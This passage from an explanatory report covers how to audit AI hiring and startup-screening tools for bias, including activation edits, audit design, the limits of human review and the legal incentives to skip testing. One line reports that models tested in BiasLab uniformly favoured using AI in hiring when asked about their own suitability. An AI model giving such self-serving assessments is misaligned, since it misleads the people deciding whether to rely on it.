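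The instructions that Karvonen and Marks tested stopped working once the prompt described the company. In the open model Mistral Small, for example, the average gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. The researchers then edited the models' internal representations instead. As a model reads, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about Black and white people, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction associated with race. They did the same for gender. Whenever the model ran, they moved each activation to the midpoint along these directions:

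new activation = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v* is the original activation, *u* is the direction, *v*·*u* is the activation's position along it, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. If the midpoint is 2 and an activation is at 5, the edit moves it back by 3 and does not change anything unrelated to that direction.

In four models with public weights, the edit cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. The directions came from a separate set of invented texts, so the edit was not tailored to the test résumés. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.5 points or less in two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the other two. The average acceptance rate in settings without bias changed by at most 1.8 points.

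These results are much stronger than those for instructions, but neither MMLU nor an acceptance rate shows whether an edited model can still identify the better applicant, so the employer would need to repeat its validity test. The edits covered only Black and white candidates and men and women. They also require access to the model's internals, so a deployer that uses GPT or Claude through the provider's service cannot apply them. It can switch models instead, but would then have to repeat the whole audit.

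### Who checks the work

This work has to be open to outsiders to count as a formal audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a "criterion audit" modeled on financial auditing. Such an audit requires public criteria, a defined standard such as a law, a trained and independent auditor, and at least partial publication of the results. It ends in a clear verdict, unlike an open-ended risk assessment.

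The auditor can run the tests directly or verify tests that the deployer has run. Lam and colleagues, most of whom work at BABL AI, the firm that audited Eightfold, prefer verification. They argue that auditors who run their own tests may be less impartial in judging them. But an auditor who only verifies depends on the deployer's choice of data. Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum an auditor needs, which means being able to send the system any input and see the answer without looking inside. An audit can combine both approaches. The employer could run its 5,000 pairs, and the auditor could rerun 200 of them and add 200 new ones. These 400 pairs would be too few to measure a small gap, but they would still reveal whether the recorded answers were genuine.

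### What the report should contain

A useful report lets a reader repeat the calculations and see where the results stop applying. For both deployers, it should include:

- the decision under test, the possible harm, and who ran and checked the audit
- the model version, the dates, and the prompt or its hash, with any later change to the system
- the source of the group data, the number of people whose group is unknown, and the tool's decisions about them
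- the criteria, the date when the deployer fixed them, and any departure from the plan
- the counts, rates, ratios and intervals for every test, including those that failed or proved inconclusive
- the changes the deployer made afterwards and the results of the new tests

Readers without statistical training also need to know how many people a gap affects. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reanalyses Wilson and Caliskan's résumé data to make such results clearer to people outside research. The employer could explain that its ratio of 0.90 means 36 fewer Black applicants reached a recruiter than if the tool had advanced them at the same rate as white applicants. If only two Native American founders pitched to the fund and neither got a meeting, publishing that row would reveal what happened to identifiable people. The fund can combine rows for small groups in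 the public report and show its auditor the full table.

A deployer may have good reasons for a narrower audit, and it can state them in a few sentences. The fund's statement could read:

> We tested whether changing a founder's name from a man's to a woman's affected the tool's first decision on 2,000 past pitches. Men's names had an advantage of 0.4 percentage points (95% interval: 0.7 points in favour of women to 1.5 in favour of men), within the 2-point limit we set on 1 March. We did not test for race, age or disability. Women's pitches led to meetings 0.90 times as often as men's, but with 300 pitches from women we cannot rule out a ratio as low as 0.69. We will repeat that comparison when we have 800 pitches from women. We have not tested whether the tool predicts returns.

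This is more informative than the DealsFlow paper's statement that its developers did not test for disparate impact, because a reader can check the reasons. The sample-size formula supports the delay on meetings, but it does not justify the missing test for race, which the fund could have run by putting other names in the same pitches.

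## Why developers skip formal audits, and how well the reasons hold

The developers of DealsFlow and the researchers behind the three other startup tools did not explain why they didn't compare their tools' results across founder groups. The best evidence about motives comes from interviews with other developers and with auditors.

### What is known about skipped audits

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often developers skip bias audits. The lack of a published report doesn't prove that no audit was done, since some employers in New York paid for audits and kept the results private. A prototype published without a bias test isn't evidence about products on the market either, because a company may test a tool before selling it. Many hiring systems are proprietary, as Wilson and Caliskan point out, so outside researchers cannot examine them.

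Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos interviewed 26 AI practitioners across 23 countries for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025). Sixteen left fairness out when they weighed performance, usability and deadlines, six treated it as negotiable, and four considered it a core value. Twelve reported limited or no evaluation of fairness. Eleven used general accuracy measures, which can hide poor results for one group, and only three used explicit fairness measures. The participants worked on many kinds of AI, and some were academics, so these numbers don't show how common each practice is among makers of screening tools.

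In *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), another interview study, industry professionals linked the lack of systematic bias testing to limited time and resources. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues interviewed auditors who met the same concern, as clients often began by asking whether an audit was a good use of resources. One auditor compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, starting with a claim that they must have sent the wrong data. But another had clients who shared little data until the first results showed a problem, and then gave full access. All these clients had at least contacted an auditor, so companies that never did may be more reluctant.

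### A human makes the final decision

Many developers believe their tool only advises recruiters. A recruiter can spot a strong applicant the tool underrated, and a 2024 survey found that only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. But exempting advisory tools from audits would exempt almost every tool. In its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, the research institute Data & Society argued that in most systems on the market, people make the final decision after the software sorts and scores the applicants.

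The defence also assumes that people correct a biased tool. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the experiment mentioned earlier, in which people followed biased recommendations up to 90% of the time. The researchers recruited 575 people online and analysed the usable answers of 528. Each participant completed four hiring tasks, with four minutes per task to read five résumés and choose three candidates. Four of the candidates, two white men and two Black, Hispanic or Asian men, were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. The researchers discarded tasks in which a participant chose him, which removed the most careless answers.

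The recommendations came from a simulated AI. Its moderate bias either matched or reversed the bias that the researchers had measured in three real embedding models. Its severe bias favoured only one group. Participants had to choose more candidates from one group than the other, so the researchers estimated how often they chose mostly white candidates. The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager.

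| Recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | Participants chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants resisted severe bias a little but reproduced moderate bias almost exactly. The second result is more worrying because moderate bias is closer to what real models show. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices when the bias was severe. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference.

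Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing, a timed sorting exercise that measures unconscious links between groups and traits and is common in bias training. Those who took it first were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the racial stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. This result is weak support for relying on training instead of testing the tool.

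The experiment may overstate how much professional recruiters defer to a tool. The participants were not a sample of recruiters, and they could follow the AI without choosing a much worse candidate, because the four main candidates were about equally good. A recruiter might object if a tool recommended someone clearly worse.

Evidence from working recruiters is more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 recruitment jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each job, software recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could view or skip the list, then search the database themselves. The researchers divided the percentage of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the corresponding percentage of men.

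This ratio was 0.81 when recruiters skipped the list and 0.85 when they looked at it. It would have been 0.70 if they had simply contacted the software's top candidates. Recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the job's difficulty or industry, so the gap between 0.81 and 0.85 may reflect different jobs. Comparing candidates within the jobs where recruiters used the list avoids this problem. In those jobs, the ratio was 0.71 for the top recommendations, 0.79 for the candidates recruiters contacted from the list, and 0.88 for those they found afterwards.

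The Danish recruiters partly corrected the gap, mostly by finding people outside the recommended list. A recruiter who receives only a shortlist can't do this, and when software rejects applicants automatically, as DealsFlow can, nobody can correct the decision. Good software may also make reviewers less careful. Kaya and Bogers cite research by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when using a better one.

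*AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a Brookings piece by the researchers who ran the American experiment, argues that rules requiring a human in the loop don't solve the problem. The Danish results suggest that human review can help, but how much depends on what reviewers see and how much time they have. Human review is therefore another stage for an audit to measure and doesn't justify skipping any part of the audit.

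### The names are gone, or the provider has tested the model

Removing names is worth doing, because a name cannot affect a model's output if it isn't in the input. A developer who removes names can replace the usual name-swap test with a simple check that the removal works. But proxies for sensitive traits remain in the file. *Trust and Transparency in AI* found that practitioners who worked closely with models were well aware that models can infer sensitive facts they weren't given.

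Jobindex has hidden names, photos, birth dates and gender from its recruiters since 2021, yet they still contacted women less often than men. Hiding names therefore did not produce equal rates, but the gap does not prove discrimination, because it was measured against the whole database and not against the people qualified for each job. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the software may have learned a bias from the period when recruiters could still see names and photos, in which case hiding them later would not have removed it.

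A test by the model's provider can also help a developer avoid a model with a known problem, and a provider can afford larger tests than most of its customers. But the provider's test uses a different prompt, cut-off and applicants from the customer's, and any of these differences can change the result. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on generative models, the same model can receive opposite fairness verdicts under different test procedures. Zhao and Wei similarly conclude in their review of recruitment research that no existing study is "a portable fairness certificate". They cite an audit of a public employment service that found equal overall results for men and women, but gaps by age, by salary level and between smaller groups.

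Asking the model whether it is suitable is even less reliable. The models tested in *BiasLab* uniformly favoured the use of AI in hiring.

### No law requires an audit

Developers who say the law doesn't require them to audit are often right. Most US employers are outside New York City's bias audit law, and a fund that ranks startups has no comparable duty. An audit also takes money from other work, so a small company may reasonably put its legal obligations first.

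The interviews suggest that developers skip audits partly because nothing requires them. One participant told Boufaied and colleagues that fairness "would be deprioritized" unless someone made it a product requirement. Another said their team had faced no trade-off because it had no fairness requirement. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act has already led to work on audits in Denmark. It prompted *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), for which researchers interviewed 40 job seekers, recruiters, company representatives and other staff. They plan to use the results to help a recruitment agency design regular audits.

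The lack of an audit law is a weak reason to skip an audit. An employer that doesn't have to audit its tool can still be liable for the disparity an audit would have found. A fund faces fewer legal risks, but biased scores could still make it miss good investments. A vendor that advertises its tool as fair has a further reason to test it. Cen and Alur compare this with the car industry, where outside audits check the claims that manufacturers make to gain an advantage over competitors. The lack of a law does give a developer more freedom to choose the type of audit.

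### When a smaller audit is enough

Missing demographic data is a good reason to postpone an outcome audit. Data on race, health and similar traits is sensitive, and a company that never collects it cannot leak it. In a 2025 order in *Mobley v. Workday*, the court accepted Workday's statement that it had no data on group membership for the records the plaintiffs had asked about. A company without demographic data can still run paired tests.

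A company can also start collecting the demographic data, or estimate some of it. Jobindex stopped asking for gender in 2021 so that recruiters could not take it into account, which later made its tool harder to audit. Kaya and Bogers therefore estimated gender from first names, using about 600,000 pairs of names and self-reported genders. When they tested the method on people whose gender they knew, it gave an answer for 94.5% of them and was almost always right. The main patterns were the same when they used only self-reported gender. Race and disability are much harder to estimate, but a company that chooses not to collect data cannot use the lack of it indefinitely as a reason to skip an audit.

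Small samples have a similar effect. A fund may need decades of investments to detect a disparity in whom it backs, so it can reasonably leave out a conclusion about those decisions. It can still test the tool's initial screening by running altered copies of old pitches through it. Vendors have less reason to skip the audit. If 200 small employers each receive 100 applications a year, none has enough data alone, but their shared vendor has 20,000 records. Pooling the records could hide a gap at one employer, but it would reveal a problem common to most employers.

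Cost and the lack of an agreed standard are harder to dismiss. Lam and colleagues, who sell audits, acknowledge that the field lacks defined norms and standard practices. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists restricted data, disputes over who counts as a legitimate auditor, and doubts about which fairness measure to use as problems. A developer could pay for an audit and then find that customers or regulators don't accept it. According to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System*, most public audits of commercial systems take researchers a lot of manual work and run only once. Free software such as Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 calculates fairness measures, but users have to organise the rest of the audit themselves, as *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) points out.

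The test can be cheap. A paired test with 5,000 pairs needs 10,000 calls to the model. If each call uses 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and the provider charges $2 per million tokens, the calls cost $60. The staff time to prepare and check the files and analyse the results would cost much more, but the team can reuse most of that work in the next test. Cen and Alur recommend black-box testing partly because it takes fewer resources than inspecting a system's internals and still works when the underlying model changes.

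A developer can also choose a measure without waiting for a standard. For the Jobindex study, Kaya and Bogers used one that their earlier interviews with job seekers, recruiters and companies had supported. Disagreement about definitions may be less of an obstacle than developers suggest. When Boufaied and colleagues asked what made fairness hard to validate, ten participants mentioned poor or unrepresentative data, and only two mentioned unclear definitions. High costs and unsettled standards justify limiting an audit to the riskiest decision, with criteria the developer publishes in advance, but they don't justify skipping the audit altogether.

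### Accuracy before fairness

An early prototype may change every week, so a full audit could be out of date before anyone reads it. It also makes sense to check whether the tool can tell strong candidates from weak ones before testing it for bias. *Fairness Is Not Enough* warns that audits often assume the tool is competent, and that a tool that can't judge résumés may look neutral because it treats everyone equally badly.

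That justifies delaying a bias test but not skipping it. But if developers measure accuracy against biased past decisions, improving accuracy can make the tool less fair. Changes also tend to take more work once other parts of the product depend on the model. The pairs of stronger and weaker candidates described earlier can test both accuracy and bias, so an early check needs little extra work.

A delayed audit should still happen before the tool affects a real applicant or founder. A company that uses a tool to reject people has already deployed it, even if it calls the tool a prototype. If a deadline leaves no time to resolve a problem, the developer can at least tell the customer which fairness issues remain, as one of Boufaied and colleagues' participants does. The customer can then decide whether to wait.

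### A bad result can become evidence

Unlike the other reasons, fear of lawsuits can make it profitable to skip even a free audit. Rejected applicants know only their own results. To show disparate impact, they need selection rates by group, which usually means suing, obtaining records and paying experts. A published audit gives them some of this evidence before they sue. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that audit reports could be the basis for lawsuits or action by regulators.

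Suppose an employer thinks there is a 40% chance that its tool has an unlawful disparity, and that losing a lawsuit over it would cost $5 million. If nobody has tested the tool, it expects applicants to have a 1% chance of proving the disparity. If it publishes a bad result and changes nothing, that chance rises to 10%. The expected cost is

without an audit: 0.40 × 0.01 × $5 million = $20,000

with a published audit: 0.40 × 0.10 × $5 million = $200,000

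The numbers are invented, but the employer saves money by not testing whenever publishing the result would make a successful lawsuit much more likely. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues discuss this incentive as deliberate ignorance, which means avoiding information because it could create legal risk. They point out that lawyers may advise an employer that breaking New York's law is safer than publishing evidence against itself. Environmental regulation has a similar problem, because companies that must monitor their own pollution have a reason to avoid finding any.

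An employer can be liable for a gap it never measured, because disparate impact doesn't require intent. An employer that skips an audit to limit its liability also loses the audit's main benefit, which is the chance to fix the tool. If a bad result leads it to remove an irrelevant criterion, later applicants no longer suffer the disparity and have no claim over it. An employer that waits for a lawsuit may have several more years of rejected applicants to compensate.

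Choosing not to test may protect a fund better than it protects an employer. A founder who sues under Section 1981 has to prove intent, and a fund that has never tested its tool has created no record that it knew of a racial bias. If a fund tests its tool, finds a bias and keeps using the tool, the test could help a founder argue that the discrimination was intentional. This risk is a strong reason to correct a bias after finding it, but it also gives a fund that doesn't want to change its tool a reason not to test.

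### Legal privilege and safe harbours

Companies can use attorney-client privilege to learn about a problem without giving the evidence to their opponents. The privilege protects confidential communications between a lawyer and a client for the purpose of legal advice. It normally does not protect the underlying facts, and the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* relied on that distinction. But Maatman and colleagues report that the court let Workday keep its bias-testing data private because Workday's lawyers had selected the data.

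A private test is better for applicants than no test if the company then corrects the tool, but outsiders can't tell whether it did or whether the test was any good. The protection also doesn't cover an employer's ordinary hiring records, so applicants may still be able to obtain them and calculate the selection rates themselves. In Workday's case, the employers own those records (CDF Labor Law, 2026), so the plaintiffs could not get them from Workday.

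A company with a serious legal concern can test privately first, fix what it finds, and then commission a separate audit of the corrected tool for publication. This justifies a short delay in publishing. The company would mislead people if it advertised the private test as proof of fairness but refused to show it to anyone.

A safe harbour rule would change the incentive more directly by protecting a company from some liability if it met conditions such as auditing its tool and publishing the result. When Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024, no federal body had offered this protection to employers that published audits under a state or local law. Colorado's abandoned 2024 act contained a limited version, which would have presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it followed the act's requirements, including the requirement to assess the tool's impact.

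The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lending law, takes a more targeted approach. A lender that voluntarily tests its own compliance can keep the results out of court if it corrects any likely violation it finds. The loan files aren't protected, so a rejected borrower can still use them as evidence. A similar rule for hiring would remove much of the legal risk that auditing creates, and applicants could still sue.

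The main objection is that a safe harbour could reward weak audits. In the earlier New York example, a tool had an impact ratio of 0.82 at the median score but 0.40 at the employer's real cut-off. If any audit that met the city's rules brought immunity, the employer could publish the 0.82 and be protected from a lawsuit over the 0.40. Applicants would be worse off than if nobody had audited the tool. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey of the auditing field, warns that claims to have passed an audit are hard to verify and may make bias and harm worse. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that audits alone are unlikely to hold companies accountable and that the institutions around them matter too.

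Stricter conditions would answer much of this objection. The law could require that audits report results at the employer's real cut-off, that employers correct any unjustified disparity, and that a regulator occasionally repeat the tests. It could also bar plaintiffs from using the audit as evidence but let them use any other evidence. Fewer employers would volunteer, but those that didn't would still face full liability.
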